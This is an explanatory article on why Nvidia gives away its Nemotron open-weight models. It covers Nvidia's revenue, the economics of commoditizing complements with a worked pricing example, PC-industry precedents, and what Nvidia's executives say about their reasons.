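# Why Nvidia gives away AI models, and what that means for restricting model weights

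## What does Nvidia give away, and what does it keep?

Nvidia is an American chip designer that first became known for graphics processors (GPUs) for personal computers. GPUs also suit the arithmetic behind modern AI, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most AI developers now build and run their models on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia sells this hardware at a very high margin. It also builds its own AI models and lets anyone download, use and change many of them for free, often along with the data and methods behind them. Training such models is expensive, and some of Nvidia's biggest customers depend on selling models that compete with the free ones.

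### The layers of the AI industry

Nvidia (2026) describes the AI industry as a five-layer cake in its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. From bottom to top, the layers are energy, chips and systems, infrastructure, models, and applications. The table adds the kinds of firm that earn money in each layer.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who earns money there |
|---|---|---|
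| Energy | Electricity for data centers | Utilities and power producers |
| Chips and systems | Processors, networking equipment, complete racks of machines | Nvidia, and rivals such as AMD and Huawei |
| Infrastructure | Data centers and rented computing time | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle; specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius |
| Models | Trained AI models, usually at a price per unit of text | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
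| Applications | Software that puts models to work in coding, customer support, drug discovery and so on | Software companies, from start-ups to SAP and Salesforce |

Companies in each layer buy from companies in the layers below. Someone who subscribes to a coding assistant pays an application company, which pays a model company for the text its model reads and writes. The model company pays a cloud provider for time on its machines, and the cloud provider has paid Nvidia for the machines and pays a utility for the power. This is a chipmaker's picture, drawn for shareholders. It shows who pays whom well enough, but real companies work in more than one layer. Google, for example, designs its own chips, rents out data centers, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them.

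Nvidia earns almost all its income from chips and systems. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. The gross margin was 74.8%, so producing the goods cost about 25 cents per dollar of sales. Data-center products brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93% of revenue. A summary of the filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), divides data-center revenue by type of buyer. "Hyperscale" companies, the giant cloud and internet firms, account for $60.1 billion. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises account for $47.5 billion, nearly three times what they spent a year earlier. This second group is probably also the most likely to use free models, since several of the giants train their own.

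These were Nvidia's first results since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is filling the post temporarily. Huang had set the company's policy on open models and argued for them publicly under his own name.

### Models, weights and tokens

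A language model is a very large mathematical function whose response to a given text depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a developer has the model predict each next token, a word or part of one, in enormous amounts of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The weights then stay fixed, and running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Model companies quote their prices in dollars per million tokens.

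A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. A chipmaker's sales therefore depend more and more on how much people use AI, and less on how many companies train new models. Nvidia states in its annual report that inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send text and get text back, and the developer can charge for each token, watch for abuse, change the model at any time or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file of weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, train it further on their own data, or remove behavior they dislike, and the developer can neither see this nor take the file back. Nvidia and others often call such models "open source", though stricter definitions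 also require the code and some account of the training data.

Running a free model still costs money, because someone has to supply the hardware. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 240 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, or about 60 gigabytes if compressed to four bits per parameter. Even the compressed version is too large for an ordinary gaming graphics card, so users must buy or rent hardware with more memory, or pay a cloud company that has it.

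### What is free

Nvidia's main family of open language models is Nemotron. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (2026), Kari Briski, the vice president in charge of Nvidia's open models, presents it as a package of models, datasets and recipes. A recipe here is the sequence of training steps with its settings and code. Nvidia also publishes training software, such as its NeMo libraries, so that others can carry out the steps.

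With the weights alone, a bank or a hospital can run and adapt a Nemotron model. With the training data and recipe that Nvidia also releases, it can check much of what went into the model, repeat a stage of the training with its own changes, or use the data to train a different model. Many developers of open-weight models publish only the weights and a technical paper. Nvidia releases much of its training data but not all of it, so an outsider cannot rebuild a Nemotron model exactly.

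One example is Nemotron 3 Super, from March 2026, which has about 120 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. (The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* gives the size as 128 billion.) Only about 12 billion parameters are active for any one token, because the model contains many specialized sub-networks and a small routing component picks a few of them each time. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Nemotron 3 Super needs roughly 24 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 240 billion. The matching rule for training is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 12 billion × 25 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

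The model also mixes two kinds of layer. Standard Transformer layers, which most language models use, compare each token with every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. The newer Mamba layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so they need less computation for long documents and long tasks.

The Decoder reported that Nemotron 3 Super scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scored about the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small closed model from Anthropic, and lower than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B, a Chinese open-weight model of almost the same size. So in the spring of 2026 Nvidia was giving away a competent mid-sized model, but not the best free one.

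The license has become more permissive. Nvidia first released Nemotron under its own license and has since moved to OpenMDW, a standard license for AI models from the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects. OpenMDW covers weights, code, data and documentation together. Users may run, change, redistribute and sell what they receive, as long as they pass on the license and the notices that came with it, and the license does not restrict what they use the model for. A company's lawyers can approve a standard license more easily than one supplier's own terms. But OpenMDW binds Nvidia only for what it has already released, and does not oblige it to publish its next model.

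Nvidia previewed its next family of models, Nemotron 4, on December 1, 2026. The first, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027, and the larger Ultra and cheaper Lightning will follow, according to *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Nvidia promises up to five times the token output at "frontier accuracy", but the public can't test these claims until the weights are released. The newest models already released are Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which handles images as well as text, and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, both from October. Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model, should follow in mid-December. It is meant to make quick choices inside larger systems, such as whether a customer's request needs a bigger model or a human being.

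Nvidia makes these models with data and expertise from a group of outside companies it calls the Nemotron Coalition. Members include the French model developer Mistral, the search company Perplexity and the data company Databricks. Mistral's membership is surprising because it sells models itself.

Besides Nemotron, Nvidia releases open model families for robots (GR00T), self-driving vehicles (Alpamayo), biology (BioNeMo) and tables of business data (Kumo). Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets that Nvidia had placed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and called Nvidia the site's largest contributor. He also announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models from all kinds of developers, so Nvidia would own the main site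 for distributing open models as well as releasing its own. Huang promised that developers would not need Nvidia hardware to use the site. Nvidia's November results still listed the deal as an agreement.

### The "$26 billion for open models"

In March 2026 WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years to build open-weight models, and many outlets repeated the number. Keegan's *$26B* attributed the figure to a "2025 financial filing" and added that building its own large models could set Nvidia against some of its biggest AI customers. The Decoder wrote that Nvidia executives had confirmed the plan to WIRED. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, an article on a small technology site, ties the money to open-weight models in its headline, but its text describes the $26 billion as contracts for cloud computing, up from $12.6 billion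 three months before.

The filing supports the second description. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the period that ended on October 26, 2025, lists $26 billion that the company had promised to pay under multi-year agreements for cloud services. The note on commitments breaks down the payments by fiscal year: $1 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $6 billion in each of 2027 and 2028, $5 billion in 2029, $4 billion in 2030, and $4 billion in 2031 and later. Nvidia expects the agreements to support its "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own-brand AI computing service. The note contains nothing about open models. According to the note, the cloud companies may reduce, end or resell some of the capacity, in which case Nvidia would owe less.

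Nobody at WIRED or Nvidia has publicly tied the news story to this note, so the link is an inference, but the amount, the year of the filing and the span of about five years all match. If it is the right note, it shows only that Nvidia had contracted to rent $26 billion worth of other companies' computing, which is a much narrower claim than the headline's. Some of that computing presumably trains Nemotron. Some serves other research, which at a chip designer can include much besides language models, and some serves DGX Cloud. The shares are not public. The total also changes from quarter to quarter, as one would expect of a sum of contracts rather than a budget. It had reached $29 billion in the results for the quarter to July 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

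The executives' confirmation deserves some weight, because they know Nvidia's plans and the filing's readers do not. But the remarks that The Decoder reports from those interviews are about Nvidia's reasons for building models, and none of them includes a spending figure. The $26 billion can't be treated as a ceiling either, since Nvidia can also train models on its own large computers. Nvidia's spending on open models is unknown, but it probably runs to billions of dollars.

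This uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because free models would be a modest expense for Nvidia even if every dollar of the cloud contracts went to them. That would be $6 billion in the most expensive years, or less than 3% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue of $216 billion. Nvidia's whole research and development budget that year was about $18.5 billion, or 8.6% of revenue. Free models would not need to raise hardware sales by very much to pay for themselves.

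### What Nvidia sells

Customers pay Nvidia mainly for hardware. It sells individual processors, the networking equipment that connects thousands of them, and complete racks such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which began shipping in 2026. The *Form 10-Q* for the quarter ending in October 2025 breaks revenue down by market and has no line for models. Of the $57.0 billion total, data-center computing brought in $43.0 billion, data-center networking $8.2 billion, and gaming $4.3 billion. The rest came from professional graphics, cars and other sources.

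Nvidia charges for some software too. Companies can subscribe to Nvidia AI Enterprise, a bundle of tested AI tools with security fixes and technical support, or pay for DGX Cloud. Nvidia does not report this income separately, but its deferred revenue, which is money received for products and services it has yet to deliver, gives a rough idea of the size. At the end of October 2025 this stood at $2.4 billion, covering items such as support, cloud services and licenses, including some support for hardware. A balance is not directly comparable to sales, but the amount is small next to Nvidia's revenue of $57 billion in a single quarter, which suggests that paid software and services are a sideline. A company can download Nemotron for free and later decide to pay for support, but such sales are unlikely to be the main reason Nvidia releases its models.

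### CUDA, which is free but not open

CUDA, the software through which programmers make Nvidia's chips do general calculation, fits neither description. It consists of a programming model, a compiler and a large collection of ready-made routines for common kinds of mathematics, and most AI software relies on it directly or through other tools. Nvidia charges nothing for CUDA, but owns it, keeps much of the source code private and builds it only for its own chips.

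Programmers learn CUDA because the machines they have access to run it. They write new routines for it, which make Nvidia's chips useful for more purposes, so more organizations buy the chips and more programmers learn CUDA. This effect has been building for twenty years. Software for an older Nvidia chip generally runs on a newer one, but a customer who leaves Nvidia has to rewrite or translate much of its software and then find out what has become slower. In the annual report, Nvidia calls the confidence that CUDA gives customers "one of the deepest moats we have created". Investors use "moat" to mean whatever keeps competitors out.

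Nemotron has no such moat. Its permissive license lets a skilled team adapt the weights to run on a rival's chips. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for fiscal 2026 warns that open-source AI could reduce demand for the company's products if people deploy it on competitors' platforms. The warning covers open models in general, including Chinese ones that Nvidia does not control. Nvidia can at least tune its own models to run best on its own hardware, and The Decoder interprets the Nemotron releases partly as a way to keep developers in Nvidia's ecosystem. Nvidia gives away the models, from which it earns almost nothing directly, but it has not opened up CUDA, the software that ties customers to its chips, in the same way.

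The explanation to test is that models and chips are complements, meaning people buy them together, so cheap and interchangeable models lead people to buy more computing. Profit would then move from the companies that sell models to the company that sells the hardware. That company could afford to give models away for as long as this continued. If this is why Nvidia publishes weights, should that change anyone's view of the argument that developers should withhold the weights of very capable models because nobody can recall them after release?

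## How can giving models away raise a chipmaker's profit?

The idea that a company can profit by making someone else's product cheap is older than Nvidia's models. Its best-known version is in Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Large public companies were paying teams of programmers to write software that anyone could use for free, and Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, thought they were doing it to make money.

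### The principle

When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and hotels in Miami sell more rooms. Flights and hotel rooms are complements, so a hotel owner should want air fares to be as low as possible. Spolsky calls the lowest fare that airlines could sustain the commodity price, which arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods. He therefore argues that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." IBM, for instance, was spending millions on open-source business software while becoming a consulting company, and customers who pay less for software can pay more for consultants.

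Spolsky is less sure about Netscape, another of his examples. He suggests that it gave away its web browser to sell more of its server software, but admits that its managers may have just gone along with whatever their programmers came up with. A giveaway can fit the strategy without anyone having planned it, and that could be true of Nvidia's too.

Spolsky cites no source for the idea, but the essayist Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks he probably got it from *Information Rules* (1998), a business book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. In *The Information Economy*, slides for a course that spring, Varian (1998) described Intel as commoditizing the chips that go with its processors and Microsoft as commoditizing PCs. In *Standards wars*, another lecture in the course, Varian (1998) put the advice under the heading "Once you've won". Later course slides from National Chiao Tung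 University (2006) advise the winner to hold on to its position as market leader and encourage a competitive market for complements. So the advice is for a company that already dominates its market, since a small chipmaker that made models cheap would mostly help its larger rivals sell chips.

Gwern extends the idea from pairs of products to whole industries. A smartphone depends on many layers of hardware and software, all of them necessary, and the technology doesn't determine how their makers should divide the revenue. A company does best if it dominates one layer and creates enough competition in the others to push prices there down to cost. The finished product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and most of the profit goes to the one layer with little competition. Competition in the other layers also keeps any other company from growing strong enough to demand a larger share. Gwern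 compares the ideal position to that of an arms dealer who sells to all sides and does much better with three customers than with two.

Giving models away also helps protect Nvidia from powerful customers, which may matter to it as much as making models cheap. If two or three companies made all the models worth using, they could bargain hard over chip prices or design their own chips. Gwern lists Nvidia among companies that sell hardware or advertising and release many models and datasets. Companies that sell access to their models, such as OpenAI, tend to release less.

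Giving models away is only one way to make them cheaper. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* lists five things a company can do about an expensive complement: buy its maker, share revenue with the maker, agree that both will cut prices, help the maker lower its costs, or stimulate competition in the maker's market. Varian's later lecture, *Innovation, Components, and Complements* (2003), adds that a company can stimulate competition by entering the market itself. Nvidia does this with Nemotron, and it also lowers other developers' costs by publishing its data and training recipes.

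In *Information Complements, Substitutes, and Strategic Product Design*, Parker and Van Alstyne (2000) built a formal model in which a company can raise its own profit by giving away a complement to its product, or lower its competitors' profits by giving away a substitute for theirs. Nemotron is both a complement to Nvidia's chips and a substitute for closed models. But the labs that make closed models are mainly Nvidia's customers rather than its competitors, so lowering their profits does Nvidia little good unless the money ends up with it.

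### Two precedents from the PC industry

IBM built its first PC largely from parts that anyone could buy, and published complete circuit diagrams. InformIT explains that this let other companies legally build machines that worked the same way. Memory cards, printers and other add-ons became cheap. According to Spolsky, IBM had wanted many firms to make them so that prices would fall and more people would buy PCs.

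Microsoft supplied the operating system but took care not to give IBM an exclusive license, so it could sell the same system to Compaq and hundreds of other companies that copied IBM's design. These companies were soon competing to sell nearly identical machines at very thin margins, and the low prices brought in more buyers, who all needed an operating system. IBM had made its own product a commodity along with the add-ons. It later tried to regain control with a new internal design, the Micro Channel, which other firms had to pay to license, but Gwern counts this attempt as a failure.

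Nvidia has to spend heavily to train the models it gives away, but Microsoft didn't have to build computers and give them away. IBM's openness and competition among the companies that copied its PC made computers cheap. Microsoft also owned the software, which users find hard to replace, while the machines followed common standards. Varian thinks this difference explains why many firms made PC parts while one dominated PC operating systems.

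Intel is the closer precedent because it was a chipmaker. Its processors were useless without motherboards, software and plug-in devices, most of which came from other companies. Gawer and Henderson (2004), in *Organizational Capability and Entry into Complementary Markets*, interviewed many Intel managers, including former chief executive Andy Grove. They found that Intel spent considerable resources stimulating competition in the markets for these complements. For example, it helped develop the USB standard for connecting devices and let other companies use it royalty-free. Intel's managers did not believe the company could enter all these markets itself, so they needed other firms to invest. But those firms had good reason to fear that Intel would later enter their markets and squeeze their profits.

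Nvidia has the same problem with companies that sell models. It wants them to keep building on its chips while it releases free alternatives to their models. The Intel case is weaker evidence about whether the strategy works for software, since connectors and supporting chips are easier to standardize than a program or a model.

### A worked example

Invented numbers are enough to show the mechanism. One company sells compute, meaning time on its chips, and another sells access to a model. Each unit of AI output requires one unit of both, so users care only about the sum of the compute price, h, and the model price, m. The number of units they buy is

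Q = 100 − (h + m).

Nobody buys at a total price of 100, and each reduction of 1 adds one unit of sales. Compute costs 10 per unit to supply. The model is already trained, so each additional unit costs its seller nothing. If h is the price of compute per unit, m is the price of the model per unit, and Q is the number of units sold, the chip seller's profit is (h − 10) × Q and the model seller's is m × Q.

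Each company chooses the price that earns it the most profit, taking the other's price as given. The chip seller therefore charges h = (110 − m)/2, and the model seller charges m = (100 − h)/2. Only h = 40 and m = 30 satisfy both equations. Users pay 70 in total and buy 30 units, and each company makes a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total.

Now suppose models are free, so that m = 0 and the model seller earns nothing. If the chip seller kept its price at 40, its sales would double to 60 units and its profit to 1,800. It would earn even more by raising its price to 55, where it would sell 45 units for a profit of 45 × 45 = 2,025. Users would also gain, because they would pay 55 instead of 70.

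The chip seller gains 1,125, of which 900 is profit the model seller has lost and 225 is new. The new profit exists because two separate sellers set higher prices than would maximize their combined profit. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked this out in 1838, as Varian recounts, for a copper monopolist and a zinc monopolist whose metals other firms combine into brass. If the copper producer cuts its price, brass gets cheaper and the zinc producer sells more zinc. The copper producer gets none of the profit from those extra zinc sales, so it has too little reason to cut its price.

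Each company's markup reduces the other's sales, so each would like the other to cut its price first. If the chip costs 40 and the model 30, and the model seller alone cuts its price by 10, sales rise from 30 to 40 units. The model seller's profit falls to 800, and the chip seller's rises to 1,200. If the chip seller alone cuts its price by 10, these profits are reversed. If both cut by 10, each earns 1,000. Cournot's remedy was a merger. A single owner of both products would charge 55 for the pair and earn 2,025, the same profit the chip seller makes when models are free.

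How much a cheaper model adds to chip sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. At a total price of 70, a 1% cut in the total price raises sales by about 2.3%. The model accounts for 30 of the 70, so a 1% cut in the model price alone raises sales by 1%. If the model made up a tenth of the total price, the same cut would raise sales by about 0.23%. A chipmaker can therefore gain the most sales when users are sensitive to price and the model seller takes a large share of what they pay.

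If sales can't grow, the chip seller can still gain by raising its price. Suppose it can make only 30 units. When models become free, it still sells 30, but it can now charge 70 for each because users were already paying that much in total. It earns 60 × 30 = 1,800, and users save nothing. Such shortages do happen. In *The Hardware / Software Cycle*, Rickard takes a shortage of GPUs as a sign that computing has entered a "hardware cycle", after decades in which software was the product and hardware the commodity. In such a period, free models mainly move money from model companies to chip companies and do little to make AI cheaper.

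### Can hardware commoditize software?

Spolsky doubted that a hardware company could do this. He wrote that software can easily commoditize hardware, because a thin layer of code lets the same program run on many machines. But "it's incredibly hard for hardware to commoditize software". One of his examples was video chips, then Nvidia's main business. Microsoft's DirectX library let games run on any company's video chip. Microsoft wanted the chips to be cheap and interchangeable, so that people would spend their money on games. The chipmakers could not make games interchangeable, because a hit like Halo has no real substitute.

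Halo is hard to replace because no other game is quite like it, while office software is hard to replace because changing programs takes effort, even when the new one is just as good. Spolsky points out that leaving Microsoft Office is a burden even if the alternative is free. He avoided the Mozilla browser, which had every feature he wanted, because he was too used to one keyboard shortcut.

With language models this effort is much smaller, at least for programmers. Many suppliers accept requests in nearly the same format, so changing suppliers can be as simple as editing a web address and the model name. Some work remains because instructions written for one model may work less well with another, and a careful company will repeat its tests before letting a new model deal with customers. People who use a chatbot directly also have habits and saved conversations they don't want to lose. Still,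 the objection from switching costs is much weaker here than it was for Office.

Quality is a more serious problem. Nobody would have chosen Nemotron 3 Super over the strongest closed models for difficult work. A lab whose model can do something no other model can is in much the same position as the publisher of Halo.

But the free model does not have to be a perfect substitute for the closed one. Suppose that in the worked example it is worth 20 less per unit to users, counting its lower quality and the effort of switching. The closed seller can then charge no more than 20, or its customers will leave. The table shows the outcome for several values of this gap.

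| How much less the free model is worth | Closed model's price | Compute price | Users pay in total | Units sold | Chip seller's profit | Model seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 30 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 35 | 1,225 | 700 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 0 |

With a gap of 10 or 20, every user may stay with the closed model, and the chip seller still profits because the free model is available. The prices of closed models are therefore a better test of whether the strategy is working than download counts are. A free model that is worse by 30 or more has no effect, so the chipmaker has to keep improving its free model as the closed ones improve.

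Some hardware companies did commoditize software. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free software for displaying graphics on Unix workstations, because it feared that its competitor Sun Microsystems would control that market with its own system. According to the programmer Eric Raymond, whom Gwern quotes, the free system neutralized Sun's advantage and shifted competition toward hardware, where DEC was strong. Rickard sees something similar in cloud computing and concludes in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* that "hardware is commoditizing software". Amazon, which makes its money by renting out computers, offers its own versions of open-source programs such as the search software Elasticsearch as a service, so customers can get much the same program from several suppliers.

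Other programs use both the X Window System and Elasticsearch through a fixed interface. Many companies use language models this way too, so Spolsky's rule looks too strong in those cases. It still fits whichever model is clearly the best.

### When the chipmaker loses

So far the chip seller has had the whole compute market to itself. Open weights make that monopoly harder to keep, because anyone can adapt them to another company's chips. Suppose free models let rivals into the market and the compute price stays at 55. The original chip seller then earns only its share of the 2,025. To beat the 900 it had before, it needs more than 900/2,025 of the market, or about 44%. Rivals would probably also cut prices. At a compute price of 30, all the chip sellers together earn 20 × 70 = 1,400, and the share the original seller needs rises to 64%. If the price falls to 21, it would earn less than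 900 even with the entire market.

Sun Microsystems made roughly this mistake. It sold computers and supported free software for them, as Spolsky's principle recommends. But it also developed Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine and so made Sun's machines easier to replace. In 2002 Spolsky questioned how Sun would make money under this strategy. Sun later declined, and Oracle bought it. Nvidia has so far avoided Sun's mistake by keeping CUDA for its own chips.

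The 44% applies to a company that starts with the whole market and loses part of it because of the free models. If a chipmaker instead has 80% both before and after, its profit rises from 720 to 1,620, so it gains overall if the models cost it less than 900 to make. Rivals with the other 20% also gain without paying for the models, so the largest chipmaker has the strongest reason to fund them. Free models might even increase its share. Google can run Gemini on its own chips, so a customer who switches from Gemini to an open model on rented Nvidia hardware may be new business for Nvidia.

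Free weights still need hardware to run, so users in the example still pay 55 per unit for compute, which is the source of the chip seller's profit. In reality, many users rent computing from a cloud company, which adds its own markup. If one cloud company had the market power that the model seller used to have, it would charge 30 on top of a compute price of 40, and the chip seller would go back to earning 900. A chipmaker therefore needs competition among cloud companies as well as among model companies. Gwern mentions rumors that Nvidia has favored customers such as Oracle and CoreWeave over Amazon and Google when allocating its newest GPUs. That would fit this incentive, though Gwern's explanation is that Amazon and Google were designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

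Users have other expenses that no chipmaker can remove, such as staff, testing and security. Spolsky notes that economists count these as part of the price. Varian mentions a study of the large software systems that companies use to manage their business, in which the total cost of installation was eleven times the price of the software, so making the software free would have saved the buyer less than a tenth of the total. A closed model may be cheaper for a hospital that would have to hire engineers to run a free one.

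Perhaps the greatest danger to the chipmaker is that free models slow down research. Closed labs pay for research with what they earn from selling models, or with money from investors who expect such earnings. If free models eliminate those earnings, models may improve more slowly, and users will then pay less for AI output than they otherwise would have. The demand formula sets the most that anyone would pay for a unit of output at 100. Call this maximum A, and suppose it is lower when models are worse. With free models and the whole compute market, the chip seller earns ((A − 10)/2)², which is 2,025 when A is 100, 1,225 when it is 80, and 900 when it is 70. Below 70, the chip seller would earn more by not giving models away. Even if A falls only to 80, a chip seller that can still charge its best price needs about 73% of the market to break even on giving models away, instead of 44%.

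Gwern raises the same difficulty in general terms: if the other layers earn almost nothing, they can't pay for new technology that the dominant company wants. Apple, for example, has apparently had to lend large sums to its hardware suppliers so they could develop the materials and manufacturing techniques it needed.

Research on phone apps gives mixed evidence about how other developers react when a dominant company enters their market. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* tracked 6,620 apps around Google's 2015 release of its own photo app for Android, the phone software it controls. Competing photo apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* found that Android developers changed their plans when they saw a risk that Google would enter their market. Some may have moved into less lucrative areas, though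 this may also have kept them from building redundant apps. Neither result transfers easily to AI, because updating a photo app costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model. A small app developer can afford to keep going after Google enters its market, but a lab that needs billions of dollars for its next training run may be unable to raise the money.

The chipmaker could pay for the research itself. In the example, its extra 1,125 would replace everything the model seller used to earn, with 225 left over, provided it could spend the money as effectively as the model seller did. But the example includes only the compute used to run models. Closed labs also buy enormous amounts of compute to train models, and if they earn less from those models, they have less to spend on chips.

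## What reasons does Nvidia give, and what else could explain the releases?

A chipmaker with a large enough share of the market can profit by giving models away, but that alone doesn't show why Nvidia does it. Its executives have given their reasons in several long interviews. They cite designing better chips and getting more people to use AI, but don't mention wanting other companies' models to become cheaper.

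### The two jobs of Nemotron

Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice presidents who lead the Nemotron project, gave the fullest account of Nvidia's reasons in January 2026, in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. He said that Nemotron's first purpose is to help Nvidia decide what hardware to build. Nvidia's chips are fast because they do a few kinds of calculation very well and leave the rest to ordinary processors, so its designers have to know which calculations future AI models will need. For instance, they need to know how precisely a chip must store each number and how much data it will exchange with other chips. Customers can't just tell them, because finding out takes expensive experiments and companies such as Meta keep most of the results to themselves.

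The second job is to support other people who build things with AI. Nvidia sells to nearly every kind of AI company, so Catanzaro expects any kind of growth in AI to give it a chance of new business. He called this "a business decision", not charity.

He estimated that about 500 people work on Nemotron more or less full time, many of them on systems problems such as number formats and training software. Nvidia's annual report lists about 31,000 research and development employees, so this is less than 2% of them. The share is small for a project Catanzaro considers essential to the company's future, though it doesn't include the cost of computing.

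Catanzaro also said that "we're not thinking about how to prevent competition" when his interviewer, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, suggested that open models help Nvidia by keeping research on its GPUs instead of AMD's. He was talking about competition between chipmakers. Nobody asked about the profits of closed labs, so he wasn't denying that Nvidia wants to weaken the companies that sell models.

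The story he told next tends to support Lambert's suggestion. In 2006 Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley and encouraged researchers to try the new CUDA platform. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about fifteen minutes, and it ran some 200 times faster. Other academics later used Nvidia GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the boom in deep learning. Catanzaro hopes Nemotron will help some future graduate student do the same. Nvidia may not be trying to shut AMD out, but it has learned that when researchers start on its free tools, the rest of their field can adopt them too.

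Kari Briski describes the first job similarly. In October 2025 she told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs*, that Nvidia learns about storage and networking as well as GPUs by training and running large models. "We are not going for AGI," she added, referring to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). She thought enough companies were already trying. Nvidia's language has since become more ambitious, and its 2026 annual report calls its open models "frontier models", a term usually kept for the most capable ones.

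Chip design explains why Nvidia builds models, but a company can learn from a model without publishing it. Google, for example, designs its own chips and keeps Gemini closed. In ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*, Catanzaro says a team can easily fool itself about a model that no outsider uses. Publishing a model brings tests and complaints from outsiders, and keeps Nvidia's researchers in touch with researchers elsewhere. But Nvidia could get much of this benefit by selling access to its models, and it wouldn't need to give away the training data.

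### What Nvidia tells its shareholders

In its annual report, Nvidia gives a commercial reason for open models, writing that they "activate demand across the entire stack". As developers customize and deploy models, they generate more tokens, which require more hardware. The company also lists its faster pace of open releases among the year's achievements, under "AI market development".

This is most of the complement strategy, but without any claim that models should cost less or that their sellers should earn less. In his letter at the front of the report, Huang calls closed models excellent for general use. He says Nvidia's staff use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and counts both companies among those expanding on Nvidia's hardware.

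The annual filing's warning about open models on competitors' platforms shows that someone at Nvidia has recognized that the strategy depends on the free models running mostly on Nvidia's chips. It doesn't mean that Nvidia expects to lose sales to those platforms, because public companies list many risks, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

Colette Kress repeated the commitment to open models in November 2026, on her first call with analysts as interim chief executive. According to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), she supported it by saying that the number of tokens passing each week through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, had grown about 35-fold in a year, and that Nemotron was the most widely used American open model there. OpenRouter also carries closed models, so the growth figure includes their use.

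### Four-bit training and the Blackwell chip

Both executives illustrate the first job with NVFP4, a four-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell, the GPU generation it announced in 2024.

Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per number, enough for about 65,000 different values. Four bits allow only 16 combinations. In NVFP4 these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each either positive or negative. Weights vary far more in size than these values do, so the format groups them into blocks of 16 and stores a scale factor for each block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, the scale factor is 0.01 and the chip stores that weight as 6. A weight of 0.021 becomes 2.1, which rounds to 2, or 0.02 after scaling. A weight of 0.051 becomes 5.1, which rounds to 6 because the format has no 5, an error of about 18%. The scale factor takes eight bits, or half a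 bit per weight, so each weight needs about 4.5 bits. That is little more than a quarter of the data the chip would have to store and move with 16 bits, and the chip can do the arithmetic faster and with less power.

Many developers train in higher precision and round the finished weights afterwards. Briski said in Stack Overflow's *Even the chip makers are making LLMs* that this usually loses one or two percent of accuracy. A model that trains in four bits from the start can adapt to the rounding. But training involves a huge number of tiny adjustments, many of them much smaller than the gaps between the values four bits can express, and careless rounding would erase them. Catanzaro said in January that Nvidia was using four-bit numbers in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. As far as he knew, nobody had done this publicly.

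ByteByteGo reports that the team tried this because it knew Blackwell would have fast circuits for four-bit arithmetic. In this case, the plan for the chip shaped the model. For Nemotron to serve its first purpose, work on the models also has to inform the design of the next chip, and there is less public evidence of that. Briski says that people who train models talk to the hardware engineers every day and point out recurring problems while the next generation is still being planned. In connection with this process, she mentions a "context memory engine", new in January 2026, for storing what a model has read during very long tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much Nemotron contributed to it, or whether the engineers would have built it anyway.

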